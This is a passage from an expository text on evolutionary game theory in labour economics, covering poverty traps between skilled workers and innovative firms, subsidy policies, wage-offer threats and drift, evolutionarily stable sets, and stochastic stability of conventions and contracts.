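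The dividing curve also depends on how quickly each side adjusts. If workers revise their choices three times as fast as firms and payoffs stay the same, an economy with 80% skilled workers needs 36% innovative firms to avoid the trap, instead of 21%. The economy that started with 80% skilled workers and 30% innovative firms would then end in the trap.

When the speeds are equal, the trap's basin covers about 56% of all possible states. Sánchez Carrera interprets a basin's area as the probability of reaching its equilibrium if every starting point is equally likely. This makes it convenient to compare policies, but countries don't start at random points, and one that has long been poor probably starts close to the trap.

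### How much disturbance each equilibrium withstands

The poorer equilibrium is an ESS because it is strict. A firm or worker that invests alone loses, even though everyone would be better off if both sides invested. *Poverty Traps, Rationality and Evolution* (Accinelli, London and colleagues, 2011) states that rationality itself can be an obstacle to take-off when an economy is close to the trap.

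The worse equilibrium is harder to invade than the better one. The table shows, by three measures, what share of workers and firms can abandon the prevailing strategies before each equilibrium fails, assuming the share is the same in both populations.

| Measure | Nobody invests | Everybody invests |
|---|---|---|
| Residents earn more than mutants in both populations | 50% | 40% |
| Both populations return under replicator dynamics | 54% | 46% |
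| Residents earn more in at least one population | 60% | 50% |

The first row gives the invasion barriers calculated earlier. The third row corresponds to the definition that Accinelli, Bazzano and colleagues use. The replicator result lies between the two because an economy can still return after residents fall behind on one side, if the other side recovers quickly enough.

A shock to only firms or only workers is much less likely to move the economy to the other equilibrium. If 99% of workers are unskilled, more than 99.9% of firms would have to start innovating for the economy to leave the trap. With fewer, innovation would collapse before many workers had trained, partly because they would have so few trained workers to imitate. For the same reason, the better equilibrium could survive a very large shock to firms if nearly all workers remained skilled.

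Sánchez Carrera says that the poorer equilibrium is *risk-dominant*, meaning that it is the safer of the two by a common criterion. In a game like this, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two sides' losses from deviating alone. The product is 3 × 4 = 12 at the poorer equilibrium and 2 × 4 = 8 at the better one, so his statement holds for these numbers. But it doesn't follow from the model's general conditions. If the skilled premium were 8 and a skilled worker brought an innovative firm 24, the products would be 12 and 16, and the better equilibrium would be risk-dominant.

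### What different policies change

A government can change the thresholds by changing costs and rewards. The next table varies one item at a time.

| Policy | Innovative firms needed for training to pay | Skilled workers needed for innovation to pay | Does the trap remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | Yes |
| Training costs 3 instead of 5 | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| Training costs 1 | None | 50% | No |
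| Firms pay skilled workers a premium of 7 instead of 6 | 50% | 57% | Yes |
| Innovation is free | 60% | 25% | Yes |
| Government pays innovative firms 5 | 60% | None | No |

Lowering the training cost to 3 shrinks the trap's basin from 56% of states to about 30%. But at the bottom of the trap, where no firm innovates, workers still lose by training. A trained worker gets 4 − 3 = 1, less than the 2 she would get without training. Training pays there only if it costs less than 2, the difference between the two salaries.

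A higher premium of any size can't help at the bottom either, because there are no innovative firms to pay it. Elsewhere, it makes training more attractive but innovation less profitable, unless the government pays the premium. Making innovation free wouldn't be enough to end the trap, because an innovative firm with an unskilled worker would still lose revenue and pay her a premium. The government would have to pay such firms more than 4, twice what innovation costs them.

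Even a policy that brings the training cost to 1 might fail in practice. Suppose 1% of workers are skilled and 1% of firms innovate when the policy starts. Training spreads immediately, but innovation keeps declining until half of workers are skilled. According to the replicator equations, fewer than one firm in ten million still innovates by then. In an economy with a million firms, innovation would therefore have died out, and some firm would have to try it again without an example to imitate. A policy that supports both firms and workers avoids this problem.

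### Why temporary support can be enough

A subsidy can end once it has moved the economy across the dividing curve that applies without the subsidy, because the economy will then move to the better equilibrium and stay there on its own.

Suppose that 30% of workers are skilled and 60% of firms innovate. At a training cost of 5, this economy falls into the trap, because avoiding it would require 82% of firms to innovate. If a subsidy lowers the cost to 3, the required share drops to 45%, and the economy starts moving toward the better equilibrium. After about 0.7 units of time, with 57% of workers skilled and 51% of firms innovating, it crosses the curve for a cost of 5. If the subsidy lasts for one unit, the shares reach 69% and 59%. The cost can then return to 5, and both populations will continue to the better equilibrium.

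Accinelli and Sánchez Carrera (2011), in *Strategic complementarities between innovative firms and skilled workers*, conclude that intervention is justified only for a limited time. Sanchez Carrera (2019), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Poverty Traps*, recommends using an income tax to subsidise education or skill premia until the economy has a critical mass of skilled workers and innovative firms.

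Accinelli, Bazzano and colleagues work out a programme in which an outside regulator borrows money to pay grants, taxes the recipients to repay the loan, and then withdraws. Their payoffs differ from those of the training game. Workers gain by training if more than 40% of firms innovate, and firms gain by innovating if more than 60% of workers are skilled. They too start with 30% skilled workers and 60% innovative firms. Without a regulator, this economy ended in the trap in all their simulations, whether it had 20 firms or 1,000.

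The regulator gives each innovative firm a grant worth less than 3% of its revenue. This reduces the required share of skilled workers from 60% to 25%, below the current 30%, so the shares of skilled workers and innovative firms both start to rise. After 4.9 units of time, 52% of workers are skilled and 86% of firms innovate, and the regulator replaces the grants with small taxes on both groups. The taxes end at 9.4 units, when 72% of workers are skilled and 84% of firms innovate. Both shares are above the original thresholds, so no further help is necessary.

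A small grant was enough because the economy started fairly close to the dividing line. Accinelli, Bazzano and colleagues deliberately exclude grants large enough to remove the trap. In the training game, an economy with 1% skilled workers and 1% innovative firms would need grants of about 2.95 per skilled worker and 3.92 per innovative firm to put it above both thresholds. Grants of 3 and 4 would remove the thresholds, so when an economy starts this low, getting it above them takes grants almost as large as removing them.

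Taxing skilled workers and innovative firms makes investment less attractive and enlarges the trap's basin, so an economy taxed too early falls back into the trap. The regulator could avoid this by taxing all workers equally and all firms equally, because such a tax doesn't affect which strategy earns more.

Sánchez Carrera's dissertation proposes a more drastic scheme. The government taxes all firms at a rate τ and distributes the proceeds so that the share of innovative firms moves towards a target y*. The equation becomes

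y′ = (1 − τ)y[E(I) − Ē] + τ(y* − y)Ē,

where E(I) is an innovative firm's payoff before tax and Ē is the firms' average. A similar equation applies to workers. He proves that the target attracts every state when τ is 1. At that rate, however, the government takes all income and market payoffs no longer matter, so the result has little to do with the game. At a tax rate of 10% and targets of 80% for both populations, the training game still has a stable poor state, with about 7% of workers skilled and 14% of firms innovating.

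### Newcomers who find each other

The results so far assume that workers and firms meet at random. A trained worker in the trap then almost never meets an innovative firm, even if there are many of each. Suppose instead that a small group of trained workers and innovative firms enters, and that each member meets a newcomer from the other population with probability r. These newcomers are the two-population counterpart of the mutants who recognise each other in the coordination game.

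A trained newcomer expects a payoff of 5r − (1 − r) = 6r − 1, while resident workers get 2 because they rarely meet an innovative firm. An innovative newcomer expects 10r + 2(1 − r) = 8r + 2, while resident firms get 6. Newcomers in both populations therefore do better than residents when r is above 1/2. The poorer equilibrium is strict and an ESS under random matching, but even a tiny fraction of newcomers can invade it if they meet each other 60% of the time.

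The workers' threshold is 50% here instead of 60% because untrained workers no longer benefit from innovation. Under random matching, an untrained worker still has a chance of earning 3 at an innovative firm, but here innovative firms mostly hire trained workers, so she earns 2.

Even if newcomers find each other only a quarter of the time and otherwise meet people at random, innovative firms earn more than residents once newcomers make up a third of both populations, compared with half under fully random matching. Trained workers earn more than residents once the newcomers' share reaches 40%, compared with 60% under fully random matching.

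The better equilibrium isn't vulnerable in the same way. An untrained newcomer gets 2 from a non-innovative firm and 3 from an innovative one, while resident workers get 5. A non-innovative newcomer gets 6 from either kind of worker, while resident firms get 10. Untrained and non-innovative newcomers therefore gain nothing from being matched with each other.

Sánchez Carrera's model assumes that firms see workers' qualifications, which is hard to reconcile with random matching unless searching for another worker is expensive. An innovative firm earns 10 with a skilled worker and 2 with an unskilled one, so it has good reason to turn the unskilled one away. Workers can't identify innovative firms in advance, but a training scheme run jointly with those firms could solve that problem.

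The two groups must also be similar in size. If each firm hires one worker and there are twice as many trained workers as innovative firms among the newcomers, at most half of the trained workers can find an innovative employer. They do no better than the residents, even if every innovative firm hires only trained workers. Bringing together a few firms and an appropriate number of trainees could therefore achieve more than training many workers and leaving them to search at random.

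### When only workers imitate

In the training game, a mismatch between skills and technology can't last, because the corners where only one side invests are sources. But Accinelli, London and colleagues see lasting mismatches in Latin America. They describe Mexico as relatively advanced in technology but short of skills, and Argentina and Uruguay as relatively well educated but less advanced in technology. Their model, which also appears in *Dynamic Complementarities, Efficiency and Nash Equilibria for Populations of Firms and Workers* (2010), allows for mixtures by holding the share of innovative firms fixed while workers imitate one another.

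In this version, a worker who reviews her choice switches with a probability proportional to the average payoff of the *other* strategy, and never switches if that payoff is negative. With the payoffs of the training game, trained workers average 6y − 1 and untrained ones y + 2. If both groups review equally often, the share of skilled workers approaches

(6y − 1)/(7y + 1)

whenever y is above 1/6, and zero otherwise. This produces a continuum of "high" equilibria, one for each share of innovative firms above 1/6. If 40% of firms innovate, about 37% of workers end up skilled. Even if all firms innovate, the skilled share rises only to 62.5%.

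The threshold of 1/6 is much lower than the 60% found earlier because trained workers earn more than zero once y passes 1/6, but earn more than untrained workers only once it passes 60%. At y = 0.4, a trained worker averages 1.4 and an untrained one 2.4, yet workers continue to take up training.

The result therefore depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. If the state gave every worker an extra 5, nobody's incentive to train would change, but the threshold would disappear, and about 36% of workers would train even if no firm innovated. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, if the share of innovative firms is held fixed, all workers end up training when it is above 60% and none do when it is below. Sánchez Carrera notes that a rule based on payoff differences could lead to other rest points.

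Most of the high equilibria also disappear once firms can respond. When 40% of firms innovate and 37% of workers are skilled, innovating earns less than not innovating, so firms would begin to abandon it. Of these states, only the saddle, where half of workers are skilled and 60% of firms innovate, is a Nash equilibrium of the full game. The workers-only model can describe a period when firms are slow to change, but it doesn't explain a permanent mismatch.

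### An innovation trap with plenty of skills

Sanchez-Carrera, Ille and Travaglini (2021), in *Macrodynamic Modeling of Innovation Equilibria and Traps*, approach the mismatch from the other side. They ask why southern European countries have educated workforces but little research and slow growth. In their model, firms decide whether to innovate by comparing profits, while the average quality of human capital, h, changes according to

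h′ = γ₀ − γ₁h + γ₂y.

The first term represents basic education and experience, the second the loss of skills that become outdated or go unused, and the third the skills that innovative firms create. Human capital can thus be substantial even if no firm innovates.

Let f be the productivity of labour in an innovative firm relative to a non-innovative one. Innovation pays when

(1 − βh)f > 1,

where β measures how strongly skills affect the productivity of research staff. The factor 1 − βh accounts for the higher wages of those staff, whom firms hire in greater numbers when skills are better. The lead f shrinks as more firms innovate.

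In their numerical example, f = c + 0.2(1 − y)³, so c is the productivity ratio that remains when all firms innovate. With β = 0.3, γ₀ = 0.4, γ₁ = 0.3 and γ₂ = 0.1, there are three cases:

- If c is below about 1.47, innovation doesn't pay even for the first firm, and no firm innovates in the long run.
- If c is between 1.47 and 2, innovative and non-innovative firms coexist. At c = 1.7, about 32% of firms innovate.
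- If c is above 2, all firms end up innovating.

Some of the conflict between skills and innovation comes from the example's assumptions. Better skills should lead firms to hire more researchers and so become more productive, but the example keeps the ratio of researchers to other workers constant. Human capital then affects innovation only through wages and can only discourage it. Evidence that educated countries innovate little would not by itself support this mechanism.

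Sanchez-Carrera and colleagues also let a share θ of firms choose at random, and find that the trap becomes unstable if θ is large enough. However, their equation multiplies the effect of random choice by y(1 − y), where y is the share of firms that innovate, so the effect vanishes when no firm innovates. If firms choose at random, this effect should instead be θ(1/2 − y), which is positive at y = 0, so some firms would always innovate, however small θ was.

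This trap differs from the one in the training game, where innovation by some firms encourages workers to train, which makes innovation more profitable for other firms. In the 2021 model, additional innovators reduce the profit from innovating, much as Hawks do worse in Hawk–Dove when there are more of them. Each of the three cases therefore has only one attractor, and almost every starting point with some innovative firms leads to it. A temporary subsidy could increase innovation, but firms would return to their previous behaviour when it ended. To escape the trap permanently, firms would need a lasting change in the returns to innovation or its cost.

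## Wage offers, unused threats and drift

Both stable outcomes of the training game are strict equilibria. The high-wage equilibria of the wage-offer game are not, because they depend on workers' threat to refuse low offers, which no worker has to carry out. While every firm pays the high wage, selection neither preserves nor removes this threat.

### The dynamics of the wage-offer game

Let l be the share of firms that offer the low wage and z the share of workers who would reject it. With the payoffs given earlier, a low offer earns a firm 1 − 3z more than a high one, and a worker who rejects low offers earns l less on average than one who accepts any offer. The replicator equations are therefore

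l′ = l(1 − l)(1 − 3z) and z′ = −l z(1 − z).

Since z′ is never positive, refusers become rarer whenever some firms offer the low wage, and their share stays constant when none do.

Every state with l = 0 is a rest point. Suppose z is above 1/3 in such a state and a few firms try the low wage. They earn less than other firms, so their share shrinks exponentially, and only a few workers stop refusing before the low offers disappear. The state is therefore Lyapunov stable, but not asymptotically stable, because nothing brings z back to its old value.

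The quantity z(1 − z)²/(1 − l) stays constant along every path, so we can calculate where the populations settle. If 60% of workers would refuse the low wage and 10% of firms switch to offering it, the low offers die out, but the share of refusers falls to 56.6% and stays there.

After a larger disturbance, the high wage recovers only if z is above 1/3 and the constant is below 4/27, its value at z = 1/3 and l = 0.

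| Workers who would refuse | Largest share of low-offering firms from which the high wage recovers |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 80% | 78% |

Gale and colleagues observe that the high wage recovers from more starting points when firms learn faster than workers. If firms adjust three times as fast, the limit for 50% refusers rises from 16% to 40%, because low offers disappear before many workers have stopped refusing.

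When exactly a third of workers would refuse the low wage, a firm earns 2 whichever wage it offers. If any firm then offers the low wage, some workers stop refusing it, the low wage becomes more profitable, and the economy moves to the low-wage equilibrium. Weibull describes the same pattern in a game between a monopolist and a potential competitor. In that game, all points but one on a line of equilibria are Lyapunov stable, but the line as a whole is not, because paths that start near its end can lead away from it.

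### How a threat wears out

Since nothing restores z, small losses add up. Suppose that 60% of workers would refuse, and that occasionally 1% of firms try the low wage and then give it up. The first such episode reduces the share of refusers by only 0.3 percentage points, but later ones reduce it by more. After 43 episodes, about 35% of workers would still refuse and the high wage survives, but the 44th episode ends it.

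The share of refusers (z) can also change by chance, for example when workers copy one another without regard to pay. This is *drift*, movement among strategies that earn the same or nearly the same. If drift takes z from 60% to 30% while every firm pays the high wage, wages and payoffs do not change, so the drift may go unnoticed. But if 1% of firms then offer the low wage, they earn more than the others. After about 18 units of time, half of firms offer the low wage and only 9% of workers would still refuse it. Eventually all firms pay the low wage.

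The high wage lasts this long because under the replicator equation people respond weakly to small payoff differences. Under best-reply dynamics, the high wage would collapse after any disturbance. As long as even one firm offers the low wage, accepting is strictly better than refusing, so every worker who reconsiders becomes willing to accept. The share of low-offering firms shrinks at first, but some remain when the share of refusers falls below a third.

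### Continuing noise in both populations

Gale and colleagues wanted to know whether high offers can last if people never stop experimenting. Standard game theory predicts that they cannot, based on *backwards induction*, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. A worker who has received a low offer does better by accepting it, so the firm should make a low offer.

In their model, a small fraction of each population mistakenly learns a strategy suited to some other game. Let δF be this fraction among firms and δW among workers, and suppose that half of these firms offer the low wage and half of these workers would refuse it. The equations become

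l′ = (1 − δF)l(1 − l)(1 − 3z) + δF(1/2 − l) and

z′ = −(1 − δW)l z(1 − z) + δW(1/2 − z).

Noise has opposite effects in the two populations. Among firms, it keeps a few making low offers, so workers who refuse them lose wages. Among workers, it pushes the share who refuse towards one half, which is enough to make low offers unprofitable.

When both fractions are small, a balance near the high-wage line requires

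δW/δF = z(1 − z)/[(3z − 1)(1 − 2z)].

For z between 1/3 and 1/2, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8). If workers are less than 5.8 times as noisy as firms, only the low-wage outcome survives. Above that ratio, a high-wage state is asymptotically stable too. When workers are ten times as noisy, for example, z settles at about 47% if it starts above 36% and nearly all firms pay the high wage. If z starts below 36%, the high wage collapses. Only the ratio of the two noise levels matters, so the high wage can survive even when both are extremely small.

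Gale and colleagues also simulated the full Ultimatum Game. A proposer offers 1 to 40 units from a total of 40, and each responder has a minimum offer she will accept. At the start, every strategy is equally common.

| Noise among responders compared with proposers | Usual offer in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10 or 100 times as much | 9 |
| The same | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth | 1 |

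Equal noise is enough to sustain a substantial offer here, but not in the wage-offer game. One reason is that proposers here can reduce their offers in small steps. A proposer who lowers her offer from 7 to 6 would keep 34 instead of 33, so she gains only if fewer than one responder in 34 would refuse the 6. In the wage-offer game, a third of workers must be ready to refuse a low offer to deter firms from making it. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* likewise warns against directly substituting a two-offer game for the full game. It instead identifies a separate small game within the full game for each equilibrium that backwards induction rules out.

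Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be noisier because people pay less attention to a choice when less depends on it. Where nearly all firms pay the high wage, a worker's rule hardly affects her income, but a firm that makes a low offer risks losing its profit. When Gale and colleagues made noise fall as the gap between a player's best and worst payoffs grew, the simulations ended at an offer of 9 for all 16 parameter combinations they tried, with responders two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers.

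However, the argument depends on how confused workers and firms behave. If a low wage earned a firm 5 instead of 3, 60% of workers would have to reject it to deter the firm. Drift towards one half could not then sustain the high wage, whatever the ratio of noise, as Gale and colleagues point out. With the original payoff of 3, if only 10% of confused firms offered the low wage, instead of half, the critical ratio would fall from 5.8 to about 1.2.

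Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that the result comes mainly from a bias in how new strategies arise. Selection favours responders who accept low offers, but new responders choose their minimum at random from the whole range, so on average they demand half the sum, far more than existing responders. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let strategies change only by small steps up or down, which removes most of the bias, the results changed significantly. The wage-offer model has the same weakness. If noise moved workers equally in both directions, nothing would offset the steady loss of refusers, and continued experiments by firms would eventually end the high wage.

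Other assumptions about noise give different results. In *A Model of Evolutionary Drift*, a noisy person is sensitive to how many others in her own population use her strategy, and such drift can stabilise pure equilibria that are not strict. Cressman and Schlag, in *The Dynamic (In)Stability of Backwards Induction*, add rare, small mutations to the replicator dynamics. They find that this process fully justifies backwards induction only in simple games, such as the wage-offer game. Binmore and Samuelson (1996), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, argue that drift belongs in the model whenever equilibria differ only in responses that nobody uses. Assessing the high wage therefore requires evidence about how workers come to refuse low offers, as well as the payoffs.

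### Stable sets instead of stable points

The high-wage states fail nearly all the pointwise definitions of evolutionary stability because workers can switch rules without loss. Neutral stability, a weaker concept, may suit them better. Balkenborg and Schlag call a pair of strategies in a two-population game *neutrally stable* if, after small groups of mutants enter both populations at once, neither group can ever spread. They show that this condition is weaker than neutral stability for role-conditioned plans.

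Every high-wage state with z above 1/3 meets even the stronger condition. A mutant plan that includes low offers earns less than the residents' plan, and one that differs only in how it responds to low offers earns the same. The state with z = 1/3 meets neither condition. If a few firms there offer the low wage and a few more workers would accept it, both groups of mutants earn more than the residents.

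Neutral stability does not prevent drift along the line, so one must also check whether the line as a whole is stable. Weibull presents the mathematician Bernhard Thomas's definition for a single population. A closed set of strategies is an *evolutionarily stable set* if each member x earns at least as much against any nearby strategy y as y earns against itself, and strictly more if y is outside the set. Ross Cressman showed that each separate piece of such a set is also evolutionarily stable, so one can test the pieces individually.

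For two populations, Balkenborg and Schlag require a set of neutrally stable strategy pairs. If a pair of mutants lies outside the set, at least one of the two must be driven out. They prove that these sets are the same as the *strict equilibrium sets* Balkenborg (1994) introduced in *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability*. Every member of a strict equilibrium set is a Nash equilibrium, and if one population alone changes strategy, either it earns less or the new pair is also in the set.

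The high-wage line fails this test. The share of refusers can fall in small steps to the endpoint at one third, and then out of the set, without any step lowering workers' payoffs. Leaving out the states near the endpoint doesn't help. If the set stopped at 40%, a step to 39%, equally harmless to workers, would lead out of it.

Balkenborg and Schlag (2007), in *On the evolutionary selection of sets of Nash equilibria*, connect this test to dynamics. Under certain regular selection dynamics, a connected, closed set of rest points that contains a pure combination of strategies can be asymptotically stable only if it is a strict equilibrium set. The high-wage line contains such a combination, in which all firms pay the high wage and all workers would refuse a low one. The line is not a strict equilibrium set, so it is not asymptotically stable under these dynamics.

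A line of ties can still form a strict equilibrium set. Suppose low-paid workers do poor work, so that a firm earns only 1.5 from a low wage even if the worker accepts it. The high wage is then a firm's best choice whatever workers would do about low offers, so every state with l = 0 is an equilibrium, and together these states form a strict equilibrium set. A high wage therefore meets the definition if it needs no threat, but not if it depends on one.

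### Entrants who are satisfied with their choice

Swinkels (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants*, objected that a strategy that upsets a stable state may itself be very unstable. He therefore considered only entrants who play best replies to the populations as they are after entry. A set of Nash equilibria passes his test if no sufficiently small group of such entrants can move the populations out of it. It must also contain no smaller closed set with the same property. Balkenborg and Schlag (2001) proved in *Evolutionarily stable sets* that evolutionarily stable sets also meet Swinkels's conditions in two-player games.

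On the high-wage line, the dangerous entrants are firms that offer the low wage and workers who accept it. If they make up a share ε of both populations, z falls to z(1 − ε), and the firms are satisfied only if this is below 1/3. They must therefore number more than

ε = 1 − 1/(3z).

This barrier is 44% when 60% of workers would refuse, 17% when 40% would, and zero at the endpoint, where one third would. Every state above one third has a positive barrier, but no single positive barrier works for all of them, so the line fails Swinkels's test too. In *On the Interpretation of Evolutionary Stable Sets*, Balkenborg and Schlag likewise require one definition of a "small" mutation that applies whichever member of the set is resident.

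An unused threat can pass Swinkels's test. In Weibull's example, the owner of a territory may be strong or weak. A weak owner loses 10 by claiming to be strong, and any owner loses 20 if attacked. A rival gains 10 by attacking a weak owner and loses 10 by attacking a strong one. In one set of equilibria, all owners claim to be strong, and rivals would attack at least half of those who admitted weakness. Drift can weaken this threat because nobody admits weakness. But once rivals would attack fewer than half, weak owners start admitting the truth, attacking them becomes profitable, and the threat returns.

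The wage threat doesn't recover in this way, because a worker who refuses a low offer loses 1. If a worker who refuses can take another job worth 1.5, the second equation becomes z′ = (1/2)l z(1 − z), so low offers make refusal more common. If drift has reduced z to 30% and 1% of firms offer the low wage, low offers rise to about 2.5% of the total and then disappear, by which time 38% of workers would refuse. The high-wage line now passes Swinkels's test. It is still not a strict equilibrium set, because workers lose nothing if z falls below one third while no firm offers the low wage.

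### Whether a norm upheld by threats is stable

One reason to judge the line as a whole rather than point by point is that every state on it has the same observable outcome, with the same wage, the same payoffs and no refusals. Weibull notes that sets of tied equilibria are very common in games where players move in turn, because some responses are never used, and that no single state in such a set can be asymptotically stable. Accepting only strict equilibria would therefore mean calling the high wage unstable even when no firm could gain by cutting it. That seems too strict, and the set-valued definitions avoid this problem.

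In the original game, however, the strict verdict reflects a real weakness. The high wage depends on how many workers would refuse a low offer, but this number can't be inferred from wages. They are the same whether 60% or 34% of workers would refuse, although at 34% the high wage is close to collapse. Each low offer that tests the threat also weakens it. The set-valued definitions agree with the strict one here, so they disagree mainly about cases in which the threat is unnecessary or carrying it out makes up for the loss.

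None of these definitions measures how long the high wage is likely to last. Gale and colleagues argue that people can keep giving up small amounts of money if they do so rarely, as when they tip in a restaurant they will never visit again. A norm of refusing low wages could likewise last for a very long time if firms seldom offered them. Its persistence would not mean that it could resist invasion, and more frequent low offers would shorten it.

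Refusal would resist invasion better if workers gained from being known to refuse. Akdeniz and van Veelen discuss a model by Martin Nowak and colleagues in which proposers can find out how low an offer a responder will accept. In the wage-offer game, suppose a firm learns with probability r whether a worker would accept the low wage, and then offers the low wage to a worker who would and the high wage to one who would not. When firms don't know, a share l of them offer the low wage. Refusing then earns r − (1 − r)l more than accepting. If l is 5%, refusing earns more whenever r is above about 5%. But once every worker would refuse, firms no longer meet anyone who would accept the low wage, so their habit of looking for such workers goes unused and can drift too.

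## Repeated mutation in finite populations

An ESS only has to resist one small group of mutants, but people keep making mistakes and experimenting. The better equilibrium of the training game can fail once 40% of firms stop innovating. With 100 firms, 40 will eventually happen to stop at the same time, however rarely each one does. No ESS is permanent under these conditions, and the important quantity is how much time the economy spends at each one.

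Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which mutations can occur in every period, and found that these mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that matter in the long run. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar conclusion for people who choose best replies to incomplete information about the past. If these people seldom make mistakes, they typically play one equilibrium almost all the time.

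### Stochastic stability

In this example, 100 firms and 100 workers behave as in a model by Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*. In each period, each firm or worker repeats its previous choice, chooses a best reply to the other population's choices in the previous period, or, with a small probability ε, chooses at random. If two strategies are equally good replies, the firm or worker picks one at random.

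Without random choices, the economy eventually settles at one of the two strict equilibria and stays there. Random choices let it move from any state to any other, because all firms and workers could choose at random at the same time. The economy therefore has a unique *stationary distribution*, which gives the share of time it spends in each state over a very long period, wherever it started. A state is *stochastically stable* if its share does not approach zero as ε does.

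One can find such states by counting mistakes. The probability that k particular people err in the same period is proportional to εᵏ, so when ε is very small, 40 simultaneous mistakes are far more likely than 50. The *resistance* of a move from one equilibrium to another is the smallest number of mistakes after which best replies alone can complete the move. If there are two equilibria, the one that takes more mistakes to leave is stochastically stable.

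### Counting mistakes in the training game

Suppose that no workers train and no firms innovate. If 50 workers train by mistake, firms no longer lose by innovating, and once firms innovate, workers gain by training. Training would also become worthwhile if 60 firms innovated by mistake, but the first route is easier because it takes fewer mistakes.

The two populations leave the better equilibrium if 40 firms mistakenly stop innovating or 50 workers mistakenly stop training. Because only 40 mistakes are needed, the poorer equilibrium is stochastically stable, although everyone earns less there. If each firm and worker errs with probability 10% in each period, 40 or more firms err in the same period about 500 million times as often as 50 or more workers do.

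With equal populations, these counts are the invasion barriers of 50% and 40% multiplied by 100. They also agree with risk dominance, the criterion based on the product of the two sides' losses from deviating alone. Let p* be the share of skilled workers above which innovation pays (0.5), and q* the share of innovative firms above which training pays (0.6). In populations of size N, the number of mutations needed to leave the poorer equilibrium is N times the smaller of p* and q*. The number needed to leave the better one is N times the smaller of 1 − p* and 1 − q*. The first number is larger exactly when p* + q* > 1, which is also the condition for the poorer equilibrium to be risk dominant.

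Each threshold is one side's loss from deviating at the poorer equilibrium, divided by the sum of its losses at the two equilibria. The poorer equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant exactly when p*q* > (1 − p*)(1 − q*), which simplifies to p* + q* > 1. A modest subsidy could reverse the ranking. If it lowered the cost of training from 5 to 4, q* would fall to 0.4, and leaving the poorer equilibrium would take 40 mistakes, while leaving the better one would take 50.

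This equivalence with risk dominance assumes that the two populations are the same size. With 100 firms and 1,000 workers, half the workers would be 500 people, so moving between the equilibria in either direction takes fewer mistakes by firms than by workers. Leaving the poorer equilibrium then takes 60 mistakes, and leaving the better one still takes 40.

With other thresholds, a larger workforce can change which equilibrium is stochastically stable. Suppose that innovation pays when more than 70% of workers are skilled, and training pays when more than 45% of firms innovate. With 100 firms and 100 workers, it takes 45 mistakes to leave the poorer equilibrium and 30 to leave the better one, so the poorer one is stochastically stable. With 100 firms and 1,000 workers, the numbers are 45 and 55, so the better one is stochastically stable. When one population is much larger, only the smaller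 one is likely to make enough simultaneous mistakes, so the outcome depends on the larger population's threshold, which in this example is the workers' 45%.

How often people make mistakes also affects how long each equilibrium lasts. If people err 10% of the time at the poorer equilibrium of the original game but only 5% of the time at the better one, the better equilibrium lasts about 90 times as long, even though it takes fewer mistakes to leave the better one. The reliability of counting mistakes therefore depends on the assumptions about who errs and when.

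In the wage-offer game, the low-wage equilibrium is much harder to upset than the high wage. Under best-reply dynamics, a single low offer can end the high wage, while leaving the low-wage equilibrium takes 34 out of 100 workers refusing low offers by mistake.

### Contracts as conventions

Firms and workers also need to agree on the terms of employment, and many terms persist because they are customary. In *Conventional Contracts*, Young (1998) calls a contract conventional if each side expects the other to insist on it. In the simplest version of the model, a worker and an employer each name a contract. If they name the same one, they work together on those terms, and otherwise both get nothing. Every contract that gives both sides a positive payoff is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS, but stochastic stability can still distinguish between these contracts.

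The following payoffs come from a three-contract example in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2010), applied here to workers and employers.

| Contract | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| C | 36 | 1 | 36 |

Suppose first that mistakes are random, as in Young's model, and that A is the custom. If a share e of employers mistakenly offer C, a worker who insists on C expects 36e, while one who accepts A expects 5(1 − e). Insisting on C is better once e exceeds 5/41, or about 12%. Once C is the custom, employers earn so little that they will insist on B if about 5% of workers mistakenly offer it. Two small rounds of mistakes can take the economy from A to B through C, but at least 25% of one population must make mistakes before the economy leaves B.

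With more than two conventions, stochastic stability depends on the routes between all of them. A convention's total resistance is the sum of the resistances of one move out of every other convention, with the moves chosen so that together they lead to it. The convention with the smallest possible total is stochastically stable. Measured as shares of a population, the smallest totals are 0.27 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.37 for C, so random mistakes select B.

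B gives each side a third of the most it could get under any contract. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* likewise gives both sides the same fraction of their best possible payoff. Young proves that random mistakes select this solution when the possible payoffs form a convex set and include every outcome that is worse for both sides. Extreme contracts are fragile because a dissatisfied group needs little encouragement to hold out for something better.

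However, the mistakes that end contract A are peculiar, because employers who get 60 have to start offering workers a contract that would leave the employers with 1. Naidu and colleagues find it more plausible that people depart from custom intentionally, as when employers lock out workers who demand too much. In their model, people deviate only towards contracts that would benefit them if everyone adopted those contracts.

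Workers then have to force employers to accept less. When A is the custom, employers accept B only if at least 75% of workers demand it, since 20 × 0.75 = 60 × 0.25. When B is the custom, employers can restore A if about 71% of them insist on it. The smallest totals are now 1.46 for A, 1.50 for B and 1.69 for C, so this model selects A.

A also has the largest product of payoffs. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises this product, and Naidu and colleagues prove that intentional deviations select it when the populations are equal and the available contracts are close enough together. To see why, suppose one contract gives the worker a and the employer b, and another gives the worker more, a′, and the employer less, b′. A share b/(b + b′) of workers must deviate to move the economy from the first contract to the second, and a share a′/(a + a′) of employers must deviate to move it back. The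 first share is larger exactly when ab > a′b′.

With only two contracts and equal populations, random mistakes also select the contract with the larger product, because it is risk-dominant. With more contracts, random mistakes and intentional deviations can select different ones. Under random mistakes, the side that will lose can start the change, so a contract is fragile if it gives one side much less than some alternative would. Under intentional deviations, the side that will gain has to start the change, and a side with much to lose holds out for longer.

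How the model treats disagreement also matters. Young notes that random mistakes also select the Nash solution if both sides receive what they demand whenever their demands add up to less than the total.

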